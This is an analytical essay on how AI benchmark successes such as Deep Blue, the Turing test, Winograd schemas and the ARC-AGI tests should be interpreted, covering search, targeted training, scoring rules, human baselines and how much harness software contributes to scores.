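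In their *Nature* commentary, Chen and colleagues criticize the claim that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. They argue that a hypothesis revised after each success to predict failure at the next step is dogma rather than science. Mikhail Belkin, one of the four co-authors, suspects that emotion is involved. He told Johnson that the subject challenges people's standing as uniquely intelligent, as Copernicus and Darwin had challenged their place in nature.

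Critics' motives don't show whether they are right, since a frightened critic may still be right. The critics' best reply is that finding a simple solution to a task is a real discovery. Nobody knew in 1958 that a machine could beat the world champion with a fast search and a carefully tuned scoring system. Roitblat describes this as reducing chess to the much simpler problem of searching a tree of moves, and people made that reduction.

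Critics who use this reply should be able to say what the shortcut is and show that it fails elsewhere. This was easy with Deep Blue, because its builders knew exactly how it chose a move, but it is much harder with language models. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Brooks's version of the AI effect does not quite fit these models, because many people dismiss them as mere computation before anyone has explained in detail what they compute.

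An example with invented numbers shows when it is reasonable to blame the test. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a machine has a certain ability, in which case it will pass. If it lacks the ability, there is a 5% chance that it will pass by some cheap method. After a pass, the probability that it has the ability is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

This observer had a fairly high opinion of the test but even stronger doubts about the machine. The observer can therefore rationally conclude that the machine probably used a shortcut, even before anyone identifies it.

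If the same machine passes three such tests, and each would need a different shortcut, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.05³ and the probability that the machine has the ability rises to about 99%. Anyone who still explains each pass as another lucky shortcut can fairly be called dogmatic. But if one shortcut works on all three tests, the extra passes add little evidence, and the probability stays close to 17%.

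Success at chess, the Turing test and Winograd schemas does not add up to a case for machine intelligence, because it came from different systems: Deep Blue, GPT-4.5 and the pronoun-solving programs of 2019. The case is much stronger for a current language model that can converse, program and prove theorems, because critics have to explain all of these successes at once. They can point to the enormous amount of human text the model has learned from, but they then have to show that this text accounts for its success on problems nobody had solved.

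### What people said beforehand

One check on critics' good faith is whether they said in advance what would change their minds. In 2012, when no program was close to passing the Winograd challenge, the AI researcher Craig Boutilier asked its creators whether passing would alone convince them that a system was intelligent.

Hofstadter does well on this check for chess. He published a prediction that could fail, and when it seemed likely to fail, he admitted that he had been wrong about the game. He also said in 1996 that he would next be troubled by a computer that created music or literature at an artistic level. The logician Selmer Bringsjord named fiction as a test in 1998, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, though he was confident that computers would never match people. Both commitments depend on someone's judgment of what counts as art, so they are harder to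 enforce than one based on a chess score.

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require each of three judges to interview every candidate for two hours. Kapor could therefore accept all of Jones and Bergen's figures without conceding, and nobody could accuse him of inventing the longer interviews after the fact. People who treated any version of the test as decisive, and dropped it only after GPT-4.5's result, are more open to the charge of changing their standard.

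Researchers gave several warnings about the Winograd challenge before any program did well on it. In April 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably find a way to solve it. Vid Kocijan, first author on the 2022 paper, was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others proposed that programs should also have to explain their answers.

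Hofstadter gave the most detailed warning. In an email to Davis on 5 February 2011, he predicted that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the Winograd Schema Challenge without solving the problem of understanding. He wrote this before the challenge was solved, so he was not moving the goalposts. Kocijan and colleagues, who first made the email public, concluded that he had been right.

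He was right that programs would pass before they had reliable common sense. But he had expected clever tricks for one very narrow kind of problem, and the method that succeeded, training on huge amounts of text, also led to models that write software and solve open problems in mathematics. Ensmenger found that computer chess, by contrast, had produced few fundamental insights. So the 2019 scores were poor evidence that those particular models understood what they read, but they were an early sign of how far the method could go.

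The check applies to the challenge's creators as well. They had hoped that any program that passed would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and they withdrew this claim only after programs passed. To their credit, they openly admitted they had been wrong, and they did not use the few percentage points still separating machines from people to deny that the test had been passed. They also suggested what to try next, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Current models do both routinely. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index from a written brief. Anyone who accepted those suggestions in 2022 should now think it considerably more likely that language models have common sense.

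A commitment made in advance can still be unreasonable. Maudlin's refusal to be convinced by any performance is honest, but it means he can't learn anything from a test. Chollet's criterion is more useful, because it would be met if nobody could find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He can replace each ARC test that a machine beats without moving the goalposts, provided that ordinary people find the new tasks easy.

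## Whether costly search and targeted training count: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet built the ARC puzzles to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The systems that eventually did well often used methods he had not intended, such as trying thousands of candidate rules on each puzzle or training on huge numbers of similar puzzles beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether a system that reaches the target score this way has shown that ability. The question is harder than it was for Deep Blue, because people also try out rules and improve with practice.

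### Slow progress until 2024

The first public competition on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, had a prize pool of $20,000 and drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Most entrants used this approach for the next three years. The record had reached only 33% when a new competition began in 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024).

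Language models did much worse when they wrote out the answer directly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet concluded that such models store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits, but cannot combine these programs into a new one.

### Thousands of programs for each puzzle

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, got a far better result from GPT-4o. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method:

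1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as an image and in several text formats, some of which list the connected shapes and their positions.
2. It writes about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
3. A computer runs the programs on the example pairs. GPT-4o then sees what the 12 most promising ones got wrong and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that reproduce every example vote on the output for the new input, and the three most popular outputs become the answers.

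Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, using more than 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier systems. He first called this a record, then withdrew the unqualified claim when readers pointed out that an earlier system had scored 52% on the public tasks but only 34% on the private ones. His method scored 43% on ARC Prize's leaderboard for systems that use commercial models, according to *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*.

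The corrections mattered more than the number of programs. Without them, the method solved 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle.

Chollet had said in an interview that language models were "basically frozen at inference time", meaning that they learn nothing while they answer. Greenblatt replied that one of these three claims had to be false:

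- Scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning during the test.
- Picking the best of a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn during the test.

He rejected the last one. Chollet answered that anyone who generates programs, runs them and keeps those that work is doing program synthesis. That method is difficult because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, and a language model helps by suggesting where to look. He called the combination "neurosymbolic" and credited the whole system. A reader objected that if a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, saying that AI needs neurosymbolic methods means little. Another reader said that Chollet would be refuted if a language model scored highly by reading the puzzle and writing out the answer.

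Luck cannot explain GPT-4o's result, although a commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought that 5,000 programs per puzzle showed more luck than reasoning. A 10-by-10 output grid can be coloured in 10^100 ways, so 8,000 random programs would have practically no chance of reproducing even one, let alone three. GPT-4o must have either picked up something from the examples or remembered the puzzles, which were public. Memory probably doesn't explain most of the result, because GPT-4o also scored 43% on the leaderboard, which uses unpublished tasks. Greenblatt was probably right that the model learned something during the test, but it learned very little if it needed thousands of attempts where a person needs a few.

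By the end of the 2024 competition, the best score on the private tasks was 55.5%. The winning open-source entry scored 53.5% with test-time training, in which a small language model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces this technique to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who used it in 2023. The top score on the leaderboard that allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget was nearly the same, at 53.6%, so bigger models and more computing had not yet given a clear advantage.

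### o3 and its price

That changed on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On 100 semi-private tasks, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize now estimates that these runs cost $26 and $4,560 per task, respectively, compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.

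Each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the expensive run differed mainly in having 171 times as many samples. These added 11.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 per doubling, so o3 could get most of its score with six samples. This doesn't rule out search, because a model can try and reject many rules within 56,000 tokens, but the $4,560 price is a poor guide to how o3 got most of its answers.

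Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough", denied that brute force alone explained it, and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, perhaps at close to human level within ARC. But he did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy tasks, including about 9% of the public set at the higher setting. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 and a smart person to score over 95%.

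Chollet also speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, which he described as programs written in ordinary language. If so, o3 had no interpreter to check its work and came close to the result that was supposed to refute him. He acknowledged that he had earlier meant something else by "program search", but kept the name. But if any reasoning in words counts as a program, it is hard to see what a language model could do that would be evidence against his view.

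Targeted training also makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks so that systems can learn the basic concepts. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had raised the score.

*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI said that this model differed from the one tested earlier: it had less compute available, had not been trained directly on ARC, and had been tuned further for chat. Because all of these changed together, it is unclear which one caused the drop in score.

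### The case that o3 won by search

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that o3's score was due to knowledge and computing power, not intelligence. Both work at Lab42, the institute that ran the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023. They say ARC is unusually easy to search because every rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, so a system does not have to decide how to frame the problem. It can also check any candidate rule against the examples before it answers, which makes the search easier still.

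A system does much better when it can check its guesses before submitting them. Suppose, for illustration, that each guess at a rule has a 1% chance of being right. A system that can test 500 guesses on the examples will find the right rule 99% of the time. If it had to submit its first two guesses unchecked, it would succeed only 2% of the time. Pfister and Jud note that most of life is like the second situation. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who makes a mistake may not get another try.

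They are right about the test. By December 2024, a large ensemble of competition programs that were cheap to run could solve 81% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, though nobody thought those programs were generally intelligent.

Pfister and Jud's account of o3 is weaker. They describe it as trying out combinations of predefined operations, which fits the 2020 winner well, but nobody had given o3 a list of such operations, and their evidence for how it worked was largely Chollet's speculation. They also concluded that this kind of trial and error could not be a basis for AGI. Later models that reason at length have completed many freelance projects, where they cannot check their work against the client's judgment beforehand. The models still do worse on work that calls for judgment, as Epoch AI's trial found, so Pfister and Jud may have identified a real weakness, even if not an absolute barrier.

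They propose a different benchmark, in which a system would have to pursue goals in simulated worlds it knew nothing about, entering each world only once. It might control a robot that has to build a shelter on Mars, or have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe.

### From 3% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and his colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, well before o3, and released it in March 2025. The table shows how the best-known results developed.

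| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | Semi-private | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
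| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | Private | 91.25% | $0.42 at most |

The last cost is an upper limit, calculated from the computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks listed on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Competition entries must run offline, so they cannot call a commercial model. Chollet and colleagues gave them four modest graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 tasks. That is three minutes per task, about as long as people took.

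Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest and that four teams passed the 85% target. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The foundation had already decided to give the prize to the top scorer because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced, 2026 was the last year for this test.

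These scores are well above those of a typical person. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks they attempted. The figure may be higher for people who persist. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones.

The speed of the rise also refutes Vahdati and colleagues' conclusion, which seemed reasonable a few months earlier, that systems face a fundamental limit in combining several rules. They inferred this limit after finding that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. But they also reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and suspected that high spending was hiding the limit. By December, offline systems had passed 85% for less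 than half a dollar per task.

### How the winning systems work

The 2025 winner, NVARC, generated many artificial puzzles and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on them. It then used test-time training on each new puzzle. Poetiq's harness left the model unchanged. It had Gemini propose a solution, checked the result and asked for improvements, over and over. Chollet and colleagues call this pattern a refinement loop and regard it as the main theme of that year. Greenblatt's correction step was an early, simple version of it.

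*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest. It runs several copies of an open language model as coding agents, each of which writes and tests programs for the rule in its own folder. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed outputs. To fit the 176-billion-parameter model on the permitted hardware, Frieder had to remove parts of it and store many of the remaining numbers in three bits each. The submission also used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than to any one component.

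In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering could close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take fundamental science and new ideas. Frieder's account suggests that engineering has since closed much of both gaps. The large exception is training, because the competition limits only the cost of running a system. The 2026 result therefore shows that these puzzles have become cheap to solve, but not that machines learn to solve them as efficiently as people do.

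A private test set does not exclude the effects of targeted training either. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, and the grids contained only digits. The model still referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours, so it had evidently seen many such puzzles. GPT-5.2 scored lower when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, which suggests that it had too, although it kept most of its ability.

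### What very small models show

Some systems have learned only from ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes, then updates both up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar result on the public evaluation tasks from a small network trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. That network learned from the training puzzles and from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, with the answers hidden.

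A network trained this way cannot hold a conversation or write software, yet its score of 45% falls between the released o3's two scores on ARC-AGI-1. A score at that level is therefore not enough to distinguish a broadly capable system from one that can only do grid puzzles. o3's scores leave open whether it solved the puzzles in the same narrow way.

By Chollet's definition, these models do better than their scores suggest, because they start with so little prior knowledge. Vakde chose ARC as a cheap way to study how much a network can learn from few examples. But AGI also requires breadth, and a system that learns one kind of puzzle efficiently may be no closer to AGI than a good chess program is.

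This narrow approach mostly failed on ARC-AGI-2 at first. The tiny CompressARC fell from 20% on ARC-AGI-1 to 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Vakde's network fell from 44% to 7%. But Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks without a neural network, for a small fraction of a cent per task.

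### How the choice of tasks shapes the scores

ARC Prize prefers tasks that current machines fail, and this selection accounts for part of both the low initial scores and the later rise. For example, two systems might each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate tasks, with no relation between which tasks each one solves. If the designers keep only the 400 tasks that the first system fails, it will score 0% on the new test and the second will score about 60%. If the second system came out a year later, its score would look like a large improvement, even though both systems solve the same number of the original tasks.

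The actual selection against AI systems was much milder. Chollet published the original puzzles in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so the low scores of later language models on ARC-AGI-1 were a genuine discovery. ARC-AGI-2, however, was designed to resist brute-force search, and its designers had early results from o3 before the launch.

They also kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, which raises the human score. According to the forum post on the human baseline, this rule excluded more than 300 candidate tasks. Some hard tasks still passed by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task, the probability that at least two of nine testers will solve it is about 26%.

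The sequence of ARC-AGI tests can be interpreted in two ways. The favorable interpretation is that each version isolates an ability that machines still lack, and scores rise when they acquire it. ARC-AGI-1 required adapting to a new rule, and ARC-AGI-2 required combining several. Critics can answer that each version targets whatever machines cannot do yet, and that developers then get machines to do it without making them more intelligent. Both interpretations predict a low score followed by a steep rise, so the score history does not show which is correct.

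If a rise in ARC scores reflects a new general ability, the same systems should also improve at tasks unrelated to coloured grids. The evidence so far is mixed. The jump in scores in late 2024 came with better programming, but Poetiq's harness added 23 percentage points without changing the model, and Chollet and colleagues describe the harnesses of that time as specific to one domain. Case and Danger adapted their puzzle-solver to recover differential equations from noisy data, which suggests that the method carries over, although they had to build a separate version.

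During 2026, leading models improved greatly at ARC-AGI-2, freelance projects and mathematics. This fits the innocent reading, but newer models are better at almost everything, so it is weak evidence that ARC measures whatever caused the gains. Researchers could learn more by training one of two copies of a model on artificial ARC puzzles until its score rose from, say, 30% to 80%, then giving both copies a different kind of rule-learning task, such as working out the grammar of an invented language. If the trained copy did no better on the new task, its 80% would mostly reflect practice at ARC.

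The designers could also measure the effect of their selection. They could set aside a random sample of candidate tasks before any machine had tried them, and report scores on that sample alongside the main test. They could also publish how many candidates they discard because machines can already solve them. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that designers run out of suitable tasks, so the number discarded for each task kept should grow as that point approaches. If that number rose from two to two hundred between versions, it would be evidence of progress by his standard, even if machines initially scored near zero on both.

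## Whether memory and software count as part of the system: ARC-AGI-3

A person learning an unfamiliar game remembers what they tried a minute ago and why, but a language model remembers only what the software around it passes along. That software therefore partly determines how well the model can learn. This became a public dispute with ARC-AGI-3, because the same model scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another.

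### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The two earlier tests gave the solver a few worked examples of each puzzle. The new one has 135 games without instructions, and the player has to discover by playing how each game works and what counts as winning. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

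In an invented example, pressing a key moves a blue block, the block turns each time it crosses a yellow strip, and the level ends when the block fits into a gap in a wall. A player who happens to move the block across the strip and sees it turn can guess that its direction matters, look for a place where it would fit, and plan a route. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, divides this work into four parts: exploring, building a model of the game, working out the goal, and planning.

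Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures. As with ARC-AGI-2, the designers looked for pairs of games that a single program could solve, here one at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also tested levels with a program that pressed keys at random, and set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries. They allowed more wins on introductory levels, such as the first level of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries.

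The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The private games are considerably harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so public and private scores are not comparable.

### The scoring formula

The score depends on moves alone. Time, computing and the amount of reasoning between moves do not count. For each level a machine completes:

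level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the machine took. If the baseline is 10 moves, a machine that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%. A machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. The foundation squares the ratio to separate nearly human play from wasteful play more clearly. Without squaring, a machine that took twice as many moves as people would still get half the credit.

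The 1% in this example could not occur in an official test because, to save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. A completed level therefore earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. The machine in this example would have to stop after 50 moves and would score zero.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 6, for a total of 21. A model that completes only the first level, at human efficiency, gets 1/21 of the game's credit, or about 5%. A model that fails only the last level can get at most 15/21, or about 71%. The overall score is the average over all games.

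The foundation caps a machine's score on any one level at 115% to limit what it can gain by beating people. Without the cap, a machine that found a two-move loophole in a level that takes people 20 moves would score 10,000%. (The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) Extra credit on one level can make up for a weaker one, but a game's score can never exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

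The score combines how much a model completes with how efficiently it plays. A score of 64% could mean that the model completed 64% of the levels, by weight, as efficiently as people do, or that it completed every level with 25% more moves than people. Very low scores are even harder to interpret. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, and took five times as many moves as people, would score about 0.2%.

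### Whose performance sets the standard

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt apiece, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. It excluded sessions in which people rushed from game to game with little effort.

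The rule for turning these results into a baseline changed soon after launch. At first, h was the number of moves the second-best person took on a level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could put the shortest solution out of reach. The foundation replaced the second-best result with the median among those who completed the level, and it raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. When an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results. The April 2026 version of the paper already uses this rule.

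Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 8, 9, 10, 15 and 20 moves. The old baseline would be 9 moves and the new one 10. A machine that takes 10 moves would score 81% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one. The effect across the whole test was much smaller, since ARC Prize puts the total gain from both changes at half a percentage point.

Even the median is a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who failed. In this example, the five people who completed the level would score 115%, 115%, 100%, 44% and 25%, and the other five would score zero. The average is 40%, although the human baseline is 100% by definition. For the actual public games, OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester scored 48%. According to the foundation's table, people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts at those games, or 42%. As with ARC-AGI-2,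 the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to the results of a panel rather than those of a typical person.

The foundation defends the baseline as a strong but representative standard that one exceptional player cannot distort. The baseline is reasonable for testing whether a machine learns as efficiently as people who can solve the game, but it would be misleading to conclude that a machine scoring 50% was worse than the average person. It may also underestimate how efficiently people can play, because the $5 bonus rewarded them for solving games, not for using fewer moves.

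Squaring matters less as a machine approaches the baseline. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably in the runs that produced its 99.9% score, so removing the squaring would hardly have changed that score. It would have raised the scores of most earlier models, unless they had completed no levels.

### What a model could remember between moves

At launch, no leading model scored more than 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The foundation later examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation attributed their failures to three recurring error patterns.

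By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, a record at the time. OpenAI still found the score puzzlingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. It gave its explanation on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC Prize had run every model in its standard harness, deliberately minimal software that discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and deductions behind them. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

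Under that limit, the record holds at most 42 pictures of the game, since each picture has 4,096 cells and each cell takes one character. One late level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 moves, so a model that took as many would lose the record of its first moves before it finished.

OpenAI turned on two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized older material instead of deleting it when the conversation grew too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, and trains its models to work with them.

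Lost memory is therefore another possible explanation for the errors in the 160 games. A person who kept forgetting why they made their last move would also look like a poor reasoner. But OpenAI tested a different model, so its result does not show how many of those errors came from lost memory. It also reported only the settings' combined effect on the score, so we can't tell which one helped more.

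The Decoder presented OpenAI's 38.3% as beating the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already scored. The comparison was unsound because OpenAI used its own settings on the easier public games, while Opus 5's result appears to be an official score on the semi-private games. Chollet still welcomed OpenAI's work. He told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

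### Two scores for the same model

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways and announced that it would publish both results for models from then on. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the provider adapter uses the model provider's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations. Both tests used the semi-private games.

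| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

In the standard harness, the score was 24 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. With the adapter, the two scores were almost the same. This is likely because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every move, so it benefits from thinking longer each time, while a model that retains its conclusions can reuse them.

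TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting really switched off private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so its benefit must have come mainly from something else, such as a better record of the game. Retained reasoning therefore may not be the main reason for the gap.

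The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper than the best run in the standard harness. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with $26,098, or about $475 per game. TNW reports that ARC Prize also compared the cases Astra solved in both setups and found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. A score based only on the number of moves doesn't reflect such differences, so two models with the same score may have done very different amounts of thinking between moves.

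Scores from other companies soon showed the same pattern. The table combines figures from Faisal with those in ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the setup, but its figures match Faisal's adapter scores where the two sources overlap. Its figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are therefore probably adapter scores too.

| Date tested | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
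|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking of models depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter. Earlier studies of image recognition, by contrast, had found that models' scores fell on new photographs while their ranking stayed the same. The gap between a model's two scores also varies widely, from about 17 points for Fable 5.2 to 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 may be better at writing down what it will need later, a useful skill but not the main one the games were meant to test.

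A model can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's documentation says that a machine with this score has at least matched it on all of them. A level can earn up to 115%, so a model that completes every level can fall below the baseline on a few and make up the difference on others.

### The case against elaborate software

The foundation's original reason for using minimal software was that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who wrote it. To demonstrate this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, a result no one would credit to the model. In a less extreme case, a programmer who knows the games might tell the model which features to look for or give it a search method that happens to suit those games.

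In a more realistic trial, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the public games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let it run code to search its own history. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that improvements on games a harness designer has seen do not carry over to unseen games, let alone to other kinds of task.

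The same trial also provides evidence about perception. Models receive each picture as rows of symbols, so they might fail because they cannot tell what is in it. In the game where the score jumped to 97.1%, the format stayed the same, so perception was not the obstacle there. The foundation goes too far in extending this conclusion to the whole test, because the trial does not rule out a perceptual problem in the game where both scores were zero.

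Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took a more methodical approach. Their harness, Schema, makes a model proceed a little like a physicist. It has to decide which parts of the picture are objects, write the rules of the game as a computer program, check that program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol thus has three scores on the same public games:

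- 13.3% in the standard harness
- 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings
- 95.35% with Schema

The last figure comes from a more generous procedure, in which Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. But a second chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 38% to 95%. The model evidently had much of the necessary ability but did not use it until people told it how to proceed. That supports the foundation's view that the instructions supplied part of the intelligence.

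### The case against minimal software

The opposing argument is that the standard harness measures an artificial handicap. The foundation says that people and machines received the same information and neither had an advantage. They did get the same instructions, but the people remembered their thinking from one move to the next, while the harness erased the machine's thoughts after each move and left it only a short note about what it had done.

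A model keeps some memory under the standard harness because it can write anything in its notes, and Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model that takes good notes can do very well. But at every move the model has to decide which tentative guesses, such as one about a yellow strip, will matter twenty moves later. People do not have to decide this in advance, so the model is doing a harder task than the people its score is compared with.

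The foundation's objection to harnesses also applies less to the provider adapter than to Schema. The adapter keeps a model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations. These features contain no advice about games and are equally useful for repairing software, and any developer can switch them on. A customer who buys access to Astra can therefore use the system that scored 99.9%, although TNW emphasizes that this is an assembled system, not the model alone.

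The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the adapter gives the model something every human player had. For comparisons with older models tested in the same way, the standard score is better. OpenAI's best standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, and the adapter cannot account for that rise.

The boundary between model and software also moves. ARC Prize noticed that Astra described unfamiliar games as sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them and plan. This resembles what Schema had forced weaker models to do in July. The foundation had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas would pass from outside harnesses into companies' products and eventually into the models. Its example was asking a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and led to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

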